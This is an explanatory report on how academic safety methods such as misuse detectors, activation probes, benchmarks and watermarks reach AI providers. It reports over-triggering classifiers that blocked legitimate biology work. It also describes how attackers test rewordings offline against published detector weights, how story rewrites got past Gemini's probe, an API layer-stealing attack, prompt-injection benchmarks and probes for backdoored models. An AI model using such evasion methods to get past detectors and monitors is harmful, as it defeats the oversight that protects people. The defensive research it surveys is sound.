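Downloads of WildGuard have grown even though its code has been neglected. Ai2's page on Hugging Face listed 26,700 downloads in late 2024, and Mixpeek, a company that sells data-processing software, reported about 106,000 a month in July 2026.

These numbers are counts of file requests, which makes them a poor sign of commercial use. A student running a test 50 times a day could add 1,500 downloads a month if the test fetched the model afresh each time. A provider could download the model once, copy it to 1,000 machines and use it on every request, and that would add only one download. Septiandri and colleagues used bookmarks when they timed how long papers take to reach GitHub, which was about a year, but bookmarks are no better as a sign of commercial use.

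Much of WildGuard's popularity probably comes from its use in research. Many evaluations compare other systems with it, including *Protect* (2025), which presents a company's own guardrail product. That product doesn't incorporate WildGuard. Mixpeek does advertise WildGuard as a model its customers can run, but no large provider has disclosed using it to screen requests to a hosted language model, despite its good published scores, open data and support from an institute much larger than a typical university group.

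A provider's own documentation is better evidence, but it needs close reading. NVIDIA's page names Llama Guard 4, its developer and its licence. This shows that customers can call the model, but not that NVIDIA uses it to check the requests they send to other models. Meta's model card is more specific, reporting that Meta has built Llama Guard 4 into its own moderation API.

A company can also reveal adoption in a paper's acknowledgements or in a system card, the safety document that a provider publishes with a new model. Some companies give customers a list of the outside software in a product. This list would normally include a package like vLLM, but it could omit downloaded weights unless the company tracks models in the same way.

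### Does publishing a detector help attackers?

Some people object that a group shouldn't publish a misuse detector at all, because an attacker can practise on it. On a hosted service, every failed attempt leaves a trace, and the provider may close the account. With a copy of the detector, the attacker can test versions of a request in private until one passes, then send only that one.

If each rewording has a 1% chance of getting past the detector, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 versions gets past is

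1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

At DeepInfra's price, running 500 prompts of 200 tokens each through Llama Guard 4 would cost about two cents. Instead of guessing, someone who has the weights can calculate which changes to the wording lower the score most.

Supporters of open release reply that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret, a principle cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. Attackers study hosted filters anyway, and secrecy mainly keeps out the people who would report a fault. Because researchers could examine the detectors and their test data, they found that many detectors rely on the wording or length of the test examples. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, Vinay Rao, ROOST's chief technology officer, argued that organisations should be free to "study, modify and use critical safety technologies".

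A developer can also publish most of a system and keep one part secret. The Maryland watermark's algorithm is public, but a provider can keep its key private and offer detection only through an API. The weights of gpt-oss-safeguard are also public, but each company writes its own policy and can keep it secret. An attacker who practises on the public weights then has to guess what the policy forbids.

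The objection is strongest when a provider runs a group's published weights unchanged. A request that gets past the attacker's copy will then get past the provider's, unless the thresholds differ. If the provider trains its own version on other data, that version will catch some of those requests, although attacks often carry over between similar models. Other checks may catch the rest, and the main model may refuse. Publishing a method is therefore less risky than publishing a finished detector. A cautious provider also has a security reason to reimplement an academic detector, even when the original is free and works well.

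## Getting a method into the company: papers, disclosures, benchmarks, people and spin-offs

Before a provider can copy or rebuild an academic method, someone at the company has to take it up. A group can publish a paper and hope that the company's researchers read it. It can also report a flaw in the provider's service, build a benchmark or start a firm, or the provider may hire one of the group's graduates. These routes differ in speed and in what the group gives up, and a method may reach the company by several of them.

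### Papers: how activation probes reached Gemini and Claude

The activation probe took more than nine years to get from a university paper to a commercial service. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) set out to understand image classifiers by training a small linear classifier on each layer's activations and measuring how well it could name the object in a picture. In one network, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. They compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without changing what they measure. They also noted that a probe can learn labels other than those the network was built to predict, as a misuse detector does.

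Researchers at universities and non-profits later applied the idea to language models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues, many of them at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, read properties such as honesty from a model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 MIT paper by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, tested a popular tool for interpreting activations on 113 data sets and found that it did not consistently make probes more accurate. Kramár and colleagues at Google instead drew on the paper's attention probe, which they credit as the first.

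*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) addressed a problem closer to the one a provider faces. The team, from the research programme LASR Labs and several universities, trained probes on an open model with 70 billion parameters to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They compared the probes with language-model monitors on accuracy and the computation they required. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would run improved its performance. Because their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, they proposed using it as the first filter in a cascade of monitors.

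The systems that Google and Anthropic described in January 2026 contain recognisable parts of this work.

| Part | Earlier outside work | What the company did differently |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Alain and Bengio | Anthropic's probe reads all layers of the model at once |
| Attention probe | Kantamneni and colleagues | Google passes the activations through a small neural network first |
| Highest average over a short stretch of text | McKenzie and colleagues | Google combines it with an attention probe and uses stretches of 10 tokens instead of 40 |
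| Extra weight for high-scoring tokens | McKenzie and colleagues | Anthropic applies the weights to the training penalties, not to the scores |
| Probe followed by a language model | McKenzie and colleagues, and image recognition since 2001 | Anthropic passes on everything above a threshold instead of the most uncertain cases |

The third row shows the clearest documented case of a provider rebuilding an outside group's idea. Google's researchers name the source and describe their change, and the two teams share no authors. McKenzie and colleagues had not recommended the design Google adapted, because in their tests it did worse overall than three others, including a plain average. It suited Google because Google's test prompts were far longer than the academic group's model can process. A paper that reports only its winning design may therefore leave out the one a provider needs.

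Credit is hard to divide even here. Kramár and colleagues note that taking the maximum over short windows is an old technique in text classification. They write that their findings "directly informed" the probes in Gemini, but they do not say which design Google installed.

It is less clear how much Anthropic drew on outside work. Cunningham and colleagues call their training formula closely related to that of McKenzie and colleagues, but the company already had its own line of research. Its researchers had earlier trained "defection probes" on models they had taught to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared, and the probes predicted the misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then studied probes as a first stage that takes little compute in 2025, the same year as McKenzie and colleagues' work. The two teams could easily have arrived at similar answers separately.

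Neither company reports using an academic group's code. Google also automated part of the work that academic papers usually contribute. Kramár and colleagues gave a plain attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the final one did about as well as the researchers' own. A group that publishes another variant of the probe now competes with a search that a provider can run on its own data. But such a search only improves the score it is given, so a group can still contribute by finding a failure the score doesn't measure.

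A group that publishes a method gives up little except control over it. Seven months after McKenzie and colleagues published their paper, Google and Anthropic had each cited it. The group had no say in how either company used the idea, and could learn how well it worked on live traffic only from what the companies chose to publish. The two production papers list only company researchers as authors.

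### Disclosures: reporting a flaw

Providers respond faster when someone shows them a flaw in their own service. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that customers could work out one layer of some closed models from the API's output. For two older OpenAI models, this cost less than $20. The layer had no immediate practical use, but it revealed the models' internal width, which OpenAI had not published.

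According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had a working version in November 2023 and notified the affected companies in December. They then waited 90 days, a standard period in computer security, before publishing. Google changed its API after that period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

Both companies restricted the use of logit bias, which lets a customer make chosen tokens more or less likely, in combination with the setting that returns token probabilities. This made the attack much more expensive, though not impossible. Anthropic didn't need to change anything because it had never offered logit bias.

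The companies could act within about three months because the flaw was easy to confirm and easy to reduce. OpenAI knew the width of its models, so it could check the researchers' answer directly, whereas Anthropic spent a month running its detector on live traffic. The fix restricted existing settings and needs no retraining when the model changes. The companies also had their own secrets to protect, and the flaw was due to become public on a set date. A provider that ignores an offered detector faces no such deadline, and any harm the detector would have prevented may fall on somebody else.

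This team was unusually well placed to get the company's attention, since nine of its 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. A professor whom nobody at the company knows may wait longer for a reply. But finding the flaw did not depend on those connections, because another team found it independently.

How quickly a company can act on a disclosure also depends on whether a simple fix exists. The probe Google selected missed 42% of harmful requests that Gemini had rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully prevent such attacks. A group that reports another one may add an example to a training set, but it can't expect the company to fix the weakness in 90 days.

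The researchers had to get OpenAI's permission before extracting the layers, delete the data afterwards and, at the company's request, withhold the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper still won a best-paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Reduced access to token probabilities also affected other researchers, because the probabilities are useful for detecting hallucinations. It is unclear whether the attack influenced Google's later decision to withdraw token probabilities from newer models.

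Carlini and colleagues also proposed several defences, and both companies chose the simplest. This suggests that a group with a new detector would do better to show the provider's security team which attacks get past the existing safeguards, and how many of those the detector catches, than to send a benchmark score.

### Benchmarks: why a test is easier to adopt

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Providers use academic benchmarks openly. OpenAI, for example, used StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test from the University of California, Berkeley, in its system cards for o1 in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025. The table shows five outside tests in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

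| Test | Main developers | Published | What the score counts | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs | June 2024 | Attacks in which the agent obeys planted instructions | 33% |
| Cybench | Stanford University | August 2024 | Hacking exercises solved | 53% |
| AgentHarm | Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Safety Institute | October 2024 | Openly malicious tasks that the agent goes along with | 30% |
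| MASK | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | March 2025 | Answers that contradict what the model otherwise states as its belief | 27% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | SecureBio and partners | April 2025 | Laboratory questions answered correctly | 54% |

AgentDojo tests an AI agent on chores such as handling email or paying bills, where some of the material the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. xAI used the test in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), 14 months after the ETH group published AgentDojo. The same card also used AgentHarm, ten months after that test was published.

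A provider can adopt a test like this without changing its service. Engineers run it before release, so it doesn't delay any customer's answer. A few wrong labels shift the score slightly, whereas a detector's false alarms turn away customers. The same tasks work on the next model without the upkeep that a probe needs. A company can also use a good benchmark result in its marketing to compare itself with its competitors.

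The company also decides what to do about a bad result. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025), attacks in AgentDojo, the ETH group's test, succeeded 5% of the time against the version that reasons before answering and 1% of the time against the other. Five months later, the rate for Grok 4.20 was 33%. xAI may have run the test differently, but the newer card neither gives the earlier figures nor explains the difference. xAI had already released the model, and it concluded that Grok 4.20, with its safeguards, posed no significantly greater risk than earlier generations.

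Outside researchers can still prompt a company to add a safeguard by creating a test, even if they don't build the safeguard themselves. On VCT, Grok 4.20 answered 54% of questions correctly, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI reports that it added filters for restricted chemical and biological knowledge in response to its results on this and similar tests.

Researchers who publish a benchmark lose control over how companies use it. xAI ran a modified version of MASK on Grok 4.20, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists a version called MASK-Rectified. Results from different versions may not be comparable. The contents list of the August card has no heading for AgentDojo or AgentHarm, so xAI may have dropped both after about a year. Public tests also become less useful as models improve. Grok 4.20 scored 91% on the biology questions in WMDP, an older test of dangerous knowledge,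 which leaves little room to distinguish it from the next model.

### People: advisers, joint work and hiring

xAI's choice of tests may also reflect who advises it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI since 2023, is a co-author of AgentHarm, MASK, VCT and WMDP. Other providers have used some of these tests too, so the connection can't be the whole explanation.

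Hendrycks also co-wrote the 2024 paper on circuit breakers, a method developed at Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety. The method trains a model so that the activations that would lead to a harmful answer break down before the model writes it. xAI's 2025 risk framework listed circuit breakers among the safeguards the company might use. The Grok 4.20 card describes refusal training and an input filter, but not circuit breakers. An adviser may be able to get a method onto a company's list of options, but the engineers still decide whether to use it.

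A researcher who joins the company can do more to bring a method into it. Joshua Engels was one of two lead authors on the MIT paper that introduced the attention probe in February 2025. Eleven months later, Engels co-wrote Google's paper on probes for Gemini, producing the first draft and running the AlphaEvolve search, which started from an attention probe. Another co-author, Bilal Chughtai, had worked on deception-detecting probes at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote both the MIT and Google papers.

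Two people who had helped to write the MIT paper on the attention probe were on Google's team, although the reference list makes the probe look like an idea that Google found in the academic literature. McKenzie and colleagues had no such connection, so their idea is stronger evidence that publication alone can work.

Many researchers move into industry, as Engels did. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, and 20% went into academia. Brookings gives about the same industry share for 2020. These figures cover every kind of company and every branch of AI, so they don't show how many graduates take a safety method to a language-model provider.

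Outside researchers can also work with a provider through shorter arrangements. An intern can try a method on a closed model for a few months, though the company normally has to approve any publication. On a joint paper, the company's researchers can run the experiments that need internal access while the academics stay at their university. Anthropic's fellowship programme pays outside researchers to work with company mentors for several months. The fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, so they gain advice and contacts more than access to Claude's activations.

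When a company hires a student from a university group, it gains the student's knowledge without having to install the group's software, and the group loses that knowledge. Confidentiality rules may also prevent the former student from reporting what the company did with it. Hiring favours groups that companies already recruit from. A professor at a less well-connected university can write an equally good paper but may have no former student at a company to ask for a meeting.

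### Spin-offs: selling the method

Founding a company gives academics money to hire engineers, who can maintain a detector after the research grant ends. People often cite four firms as examples of this route, although one of them, Lakera, isn't strictly a university spin-off because its founders came from industry.

| Firm | Origin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Harvard professor Yaron Singer and former student Kojin Oshiba, 2019 | Cisco bought it in 2024 |
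| Lakera | AI specialists from industry, Zurich, 2021 | Check Point announced its purchase in September 2025 |
| Invariant Labs | Researchers at ETH Zurich, 2024 | Snyk bought it in June 2025 |
| Gray Swan AI | Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon, publicly launched in 2024 | Sells filters and tests models for providers |

The three buyers sell security products to businesses, and none of them is a major provider of hosted language models. Their products are therefore separate from the provider's service. Customers add them to their own software as filters, and the provider doesn't have to agree or even know.

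This arrangement avoids most of the obstacles that keep providers from adopting a detector. A bank, for instance, can test such a filter on its own traffic and choose its own threshold. But someone who wants to misuse the model can avoid the filter by opening an account elsewhere.

Gray Swan works directly with providers, but mainly as a tester. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used its attacks to evaluate new models. Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and chairs its safety and security committee. The Carnegie Mellon researchers have reached providers through papers, a benchmark, a company and a board seat, yet there is no public confirmation that any major provider has used their circuit breakers in a hosted service.

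Invariant Labs found a buyer about a year after its founders published AgentDojo, and Robust Intelligence took five years to find one. But founders spend time on customers that they would otherwise spend on research. After a sale, the buyer decides which code stays public and which products continue. Founders also have a financial interest in the problem they study, so readers have more reason to look for independent tests of their results.

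### Outside assessors

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving selected outsiders access that earlier evaluators lacked. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

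None of the four is a university group, although two academics, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and Sarah Schwettmann of MIT, founded Transluce. Goodfire is a company that studies how neural networks work internally.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Some researchers think the company has delivered much less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors' tasks are narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak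 to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Outsiders can't see how a provider's detectors perform at any stage of this process, and these programmes could help with that. Part of the work at OpenAI concerns catching a model's bad behaviour as it happens. An assessor who found a weakness there could point the company to a published method that addresses it. But assessors are there to examine the company's safety work, not to install their own detectors, and the programmes are too new to show whether such advice leads to adoption.

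A small university group would find it hard to become an assessor because it would need people who can work to the company's timetable and under its confidentiality rules. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication, which is a serious problem for a student who must publish to graduate. The group might do better to work with an assessor. Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who co-wrote the 2025 probe paper with McKenzie, was affiliated with both Harvard and Goodfire when it appeared.

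## The provider's decision: who pays and who gains

Once someone inside the company supports a method, managers have to decide whether it is worth running. They rarely publish their reasoning, but the main costs and benefits are easy to list. A provider that considers only its own interests will install a detector if

*s*·*H* + *V* + *C* > *K* + *F* + *E* + *L*

On the left, *H* is the harm the detector is expected to prevent, in money, and *s* is the share of that harm that would have fallen on the provider. *V* is the value of extra sales, and *C* is the value of meeting a legal or contractual requirement. On the right, *K* is the cost of computation, *F* is the business lost by wrongly refusing customers, *E* is the cost of engineering time, and *L* is any new legal liability.

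Suppose a detector would prevent $20 million of harm a year, of which the provider would have borne 5%, or $1 million. The detector would cost the provider $3 million: $0.8 million for computation, $1.5 million from wrongly refusing customers and $0.7 million for engineering. The provider would lose money by installing it, so it would leave it out, even though the harm prevented is almost seven times the cost. If business customers then offered contracts worth an extra $2.5 million for a service with the detector, the provider's gain would rise to $3.5 million and it would install the same detector.

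The share *s* is small when the victim isn't a customer. Someone who loses their savings to a scam email written by a model has no contract with the provider and usually can't tell which model wrote it. It can also be small when a user is harmed without noticing, since someone who believes a false date may never find out that it's wrong. The harm affects the provider only if somebody traces it back and responds with a lawsuit, a fine, a news story or a cancelled subscription.

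A detector can expose a provider to new liability because it creates records. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people from 13 companies. One interviewee said that even a weak lawsuit can reveal embarrassing material during discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 after a 16-year-old's suicide, the parents cite flags from the company's moderation system as evidence that it knew of the danger. A provider therefore has to decide how it will respond to alarms before it installs the detector.

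### Misuse classifiers as a condition of launch

Classifiers for weapons and cyberattacks have the strongest support inside companies, because some providers have promised not to release certain models without safeguards. Anthropic made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in 2023. The policy calls for stronger protections, known until recently as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model might give serious help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon.

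Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a production version of Constitutional Classifiers that at first covered only biological weapons. The company expected "moderate compute overhead" and some false positives.

Under such a commitment, the provider can't sell a model without a classifier, so *V* includes all the income from the model, which is far more than the classifier costs. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy and credited it with making safeguards a launch requirement and pushing staff to develop better classifiers, at "reasonable costs" to the company.

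The policy also sets who decides, so staff who want a weapons classifier don't have to argue for it again with each product manager. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, which another internal team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then chose the safety level.

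Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much a classifier can be worth. In April, the company had given an earlier model of the same class only to a limited group of security specialists and infrastructure companies, and had made wider release depend on safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. The classifiers therefore allowed it to sell Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the model cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. However, Anthropic had set the condition for wider release itself and could have relaxed it.

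Customers with legitimate work bore part of the burden. To release the model "both safely and quickly", Anthropic set the classifiers to trigger easily, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* calls this approach a "safety margin", meaning that the company deliberately has the classifiers catch some requests it knows are probably harmless. The company's weapons classifier had flagged about 0.05% of traffic in its earlier test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects. But they show that a provider will sometimes accept many more false alarms than a researcher might expect.

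Anthropic could accept this partly because it made each false alarm less disruptive. The software passes a flagged request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the customer usually still gets an answer. Users can turn this switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Security professionals can apply for verified access to some Opus models. Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier, and its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that the classifier now flags far fewer harmless requests.

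The benefits are harder to count. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a request that a biology classifier flagged in May 2026. A user linked to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. After Claude refused, the user turned to less restricted models through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The classifier alerted Anthropic but may not have stopped the project. If people can get the same help elsewhere, counting blocked requests overstates *H*.

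A company that has built such a classifier can reuse it in other products. In its October 2026 model reports, Anthropic (2026) lists the same chemical and biological safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 as for the earlier Opus 5. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards that also restrict some legitimate biology research. Reuse spreads the engineering cost over several products, which makes it harder for an outside replacement to pay for itself.

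OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Anthropic reports that some other companies have also added classifiers for biological weapons. These frameworks cover only a few extreme dangers, so a university group that builds a detector for invented citations or abusive messages can't point to a company's promise to hold back its next model until that detector is in place.

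### Filters for business customers

For everyday harms, cloud companies offer filters that their customers can configure. The customer usually has more at stake than the provider. If a bank's chatbot insults someone or recommends a share, the bank gets the complaint. The bank can also decide how many harmless messages it is willing to block.

The three largest cloud companies have made different choices about what customers get without asking. The table gives the main arrangements for text.

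| Company | Filter for harmful content | Charge for that filter | Check against the customer's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | On by default; customers need approval to switch it off fully | Included | Optional |
| Amazon, Bedrock Guardrails | Runs once the customer sets up a guardrail | Charged by length of text | Optional |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 | Adjustable filters are off by default; some protections, such as those for child safety, always apply | Included | Optional |

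Amazon's prices show how much a content filter adds to a customer's bill. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut for content filters, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 requests, and each prompt and each answer is 4,000 characters long, or about 1,000 tokens. Filtering both takes 8,000 text units and costs $1.20. The model itself costs $18 at the standard rates for Claude Sonnet 5 in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, which are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The filter adds about 7% to that, compared with a third at the price before the cut.

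Prices also vary by region. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists about €0.26 per 1,000 text units for the basic content filter in the company's European cloud. The same filters work on models from OpenAI and Google, so Amazon can earn money from a filter even when a competitor supplies the model.

Amazon has improved the filters in ways that matter to buyers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), a newer tier handles typing errors and up to 60 languages. Customers can also define forbidden topics and hide personal data. An academic detector that covers one kind of abuse in English would do only a small part of what this product does, even if it did that part better.

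Checks for factual errors sell best when the customer has documents to check against. A grounding check compares an answer with those documents, such as an airline's refund rules, and flags statements they don't support. Amazon also sells Automated Reasoning checks, which test an answer against formal rules derived from the customer's policies, and advertises "provably truthful responses". A false answer can still pass if the rules are wrong, for example because the airline entered the wrong refund period.

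Selling filters gives the provider a financial reason to prevent some harms, because a business that would suffer from a bad answer can pay to prevent it. But a bank has little more reason than the provider to pay to prevent harm to strangers, and scammers won't buy filters that block scams.

### Warnings that an answer may be false

A detector of false statements poses a different problem, because its alarms warn users that the product may have failed. For years, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have shown a general notice that the assistant can make mistakes. This notice costs almost nothing and needs no detector, because it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

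Warnings on individual answers would give users more information, but many would be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and a detector with roughly the AUROC of semantic entropy catches 60 of them while flagging 20% of the 900 correct answers. Users would see 240 warnings, 180 of them on correct answers. Some users would learn to ignore the warnings, and others might switch to a competitor that shows none, even if its answers were no better.

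Google tried a compromise in 2023, when it gave Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, a button for checking an answer against search results. The software highlighted statements that the results supported and statements for which it found different information or nothing relevant. Users had to ask for the check, so most answers carried no warning, and Google paid for extra searches only when someone wanted them.

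A provider can also use a detector without showing users its results. It can run a search when the score is poor, or use the scores to train the model to decline more often. Both uses can improve the product without making it look unreliable. An academic group that presents its detector only as a warning label may be offering the version that product managers like least.

Providers are more willing to publish averages than to mark individual answers as doubtful. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5, answering factual questions in 41 subjects without searching online, gave more right answers than its predecessor but also slightly more wrong ones. Such results help customers choose between models but don't help users identify which answers to doubt.

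### Why an equally good outside method often loses

Most providers that want detectors already have people who build them. For these providers, an outside method is worth adopting only if it prevents enough extra harm to justify the cost of reviewing, installing and maintaining it. Suppose the company's classifier stops 90 of 100 test attacks and a university's stops 92, including 89 of the same ones. Replacing the company's classifier would stop two more attacks, and running both would stop three more.

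The in-house team can also keep improving its detector after launch with stored traffic, which an outside group doesn't see. Anthropic runs slower monitors on this traffic to find attacks that got through and to measure false alarms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* links the 30-day data storage for these models to safety monitoring.

Someone also has to be responsible for fixing the detector when it fails. Anthropic says in its ASL-3 report that it aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a serious jailbreak. One method, for which it cites its own earlier research, is to have a language model write many variations of the attack and then train a classifier on them. A manager can order employees to work on such a repair over a weekend, but not a doctoral student at another institution.

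Providers also have more control over the schedule when their own employees do the work. Employees know when the next model is due and can prepare a classifier before its release, while outsiders usually learn the date when the public does. Managers know their staff's record and can move them to other projects. A published paper gives managers much less information, even if its results are excellent.

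Anthropic used outsiders for ASL-3 mostly to provide what its own staff lacked. Experts from Deloitte, SecureBio and other organisations advised it on how someone might try to build a weapon. It also paid people through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to attack the classifiers. A university group with unusual expertise or a new attack may therefore be more useful to a provider than one offering another classifier.

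### How employees win support for safety work

An employee who wants the company to adopt an outside method still has to persuade colleagues with other priorities. All 16 people whom Wang and colleagues interviewed in 2023 named fear of bad publicity as a reason companies act, while good publicity seemed to matter much less. Several interviewees kept lists of other companies' failures to show to managers.

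The interviewees had also found ways to make the work easier to accept. Some combined a number with the story of one affected user. One team agreed with product teams to delay a launch by a fixed number of weeks. Another offered less compliance paperwork to teams that had already dealt with the risks. Others waited for a planned change, such as a move to new hardware, and added their own to it. One participant described the aim as steering product teams rather than blocking them.

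Ease of installation often determined whether a provider adopted a method. One interviewee explained that methods applied after a model produces its output are easier to introduce than methods that change its training, because fewer teams have to cooperate. This favours guard models over probes, which need access to the model's activations.

In their review of industry studies, Deng and colleagues found four recurring arguments that employees can make. They can promise to reduce the effort involved, appeal to long-term profit and reputation, point to customer demand, or cite present and future regulation. Work on explaining models' decisions, for instance, gained support when customers visibly asked for it. Companies also prepared for laws that were not yet in force. According to several of the studies, arguing from profit can reduce the work to a branding exercise.

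The review also describes how researchers often test their tools in isolation, whereas practitioners need tools that fit the way they already build and release products. Academics can help reduce this mismatch by designing tools with their future users, but only 19 of the 161 studies proposed tools or processes for a particular application, field or stage of development.

Most of this evidence comes from outside the companies that matter here. The 16 interviewees worked in fields such as finance, health care and entertainment, and they talked mainly about fairness and ethics. Two of the study's three researchers worked for Arthur, a responsible-AI company. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied how such work is done at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A company's commitment to safety may give staff there an argument that a bank's employees lack, but competition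 over model releases may leave them less time to make it.

Employees with academic ties may influence a provider's decision. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital’s Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, studied more than 8,700 companies and found 125 sets of published AI principles. Each one-unit increase in their measure of collaboration with university researchers was associated with 28% higher odds that a company had committed to such principles. They argue that AI scientists can bargain for commitments they value because their skills are scarce. But companies that already care about these issues may also seek out academic partners, and publishing principles is much cheaper than running a detector on every request.

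### Limited budgets or commercial pressure

Providers can defend most decisions to leave out an academic detector. Installing one takes weeks that engineers could spend on a weakness attackers are already using. False refusals do harm, as biologists found with Fable 5, and an in-house detector may stop nearly all the same attacks. Anthropic's record partly supports this defence. The company spent more than a year reducing its classifiers' cost and false alarms, and published unflattering figures on the early versions.

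Critics reply that providers act much faster when their own interests are at stake. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of launch safeguards against using the model to develop competing models. Unlike the biology and cyber safeguards, these were invisible to the user. They could make the model's help less effective by altering the prompt or changing the model's internal processing. Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. Still, Anthropic had installed safeguards that risked false alarms and protected its own business.

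Commercial pressure doesn't always mean fewer safeguards. Anthropic wanted to launch Fable 5 quickly, so it blocked more harmless requests instead of waiting for more precise classifiers. A company in a hurry tends to use whatever detector is ready on launch day, which will usually be its own.

Critics also complain about secrecy. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company might hide a safety method that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it. Its author is confident that companies keep some safety research internal, but calls the discussion of motives partly speculative and thinks most of this research may go unpublished because staff lack time to write papers. Leo Gao of OpenAI reported that the company publishes most of its research on extreme risks, while Steven Adler, a former employee, described resistance to publishing such work. The essay also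 cites a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers.

Companies that keep quiet about safety research may be using it or ignoring it. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees worked at a company that was doing responsible-AI work but wouldn't discuss or publicise it, for fear that journalists would criticise it.

Records of rejected detectors would help settle the dispute if they showed how each one performed on the provider's traffic, what it would have cost and why managers turned it down. The provider's case would be strong if most of them caught little that existing detectors missed, but the critics would be right if several would have prevented substantial harm to people outside the company at a cost it accepts for protecting its own business. The independent assessors now working inside some companies could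 collect these records without publishing any customer's data.

The timing of adoption would also help show why a provider had not installed a detector earlier. If the provider had called it impractical for years, then installed it within months of a new law or a large customer's demand, with no improvement in accuracy or cost, the obstacle would have been the lack of a reason to pay for it.

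## Text watermarks: held back for years, then required by law

Text watermarks come close to that test. OpenAI had a watermark ready for ChatGPT by about 2023 but left it off. The company announced one in October 2026, two months after a European law began to require machine-readable marks on AI-generated text. Computing costs can't explain the delay, because a watermark only changes how the software picks each word. OpenAI could also have copied an outside method, which researchers at the University of Maryland had published with code in early 2023.

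### Green and red words

The Maryland method, which Hugging Face later added to its server program, splits the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token is drawn. The software makes the split with a random number generator, seeded by combining a secret key with the previous token. Anyone with the key can recreate the split later. The split changes with the previous token, so the method doesn't favour any word throughout a text.

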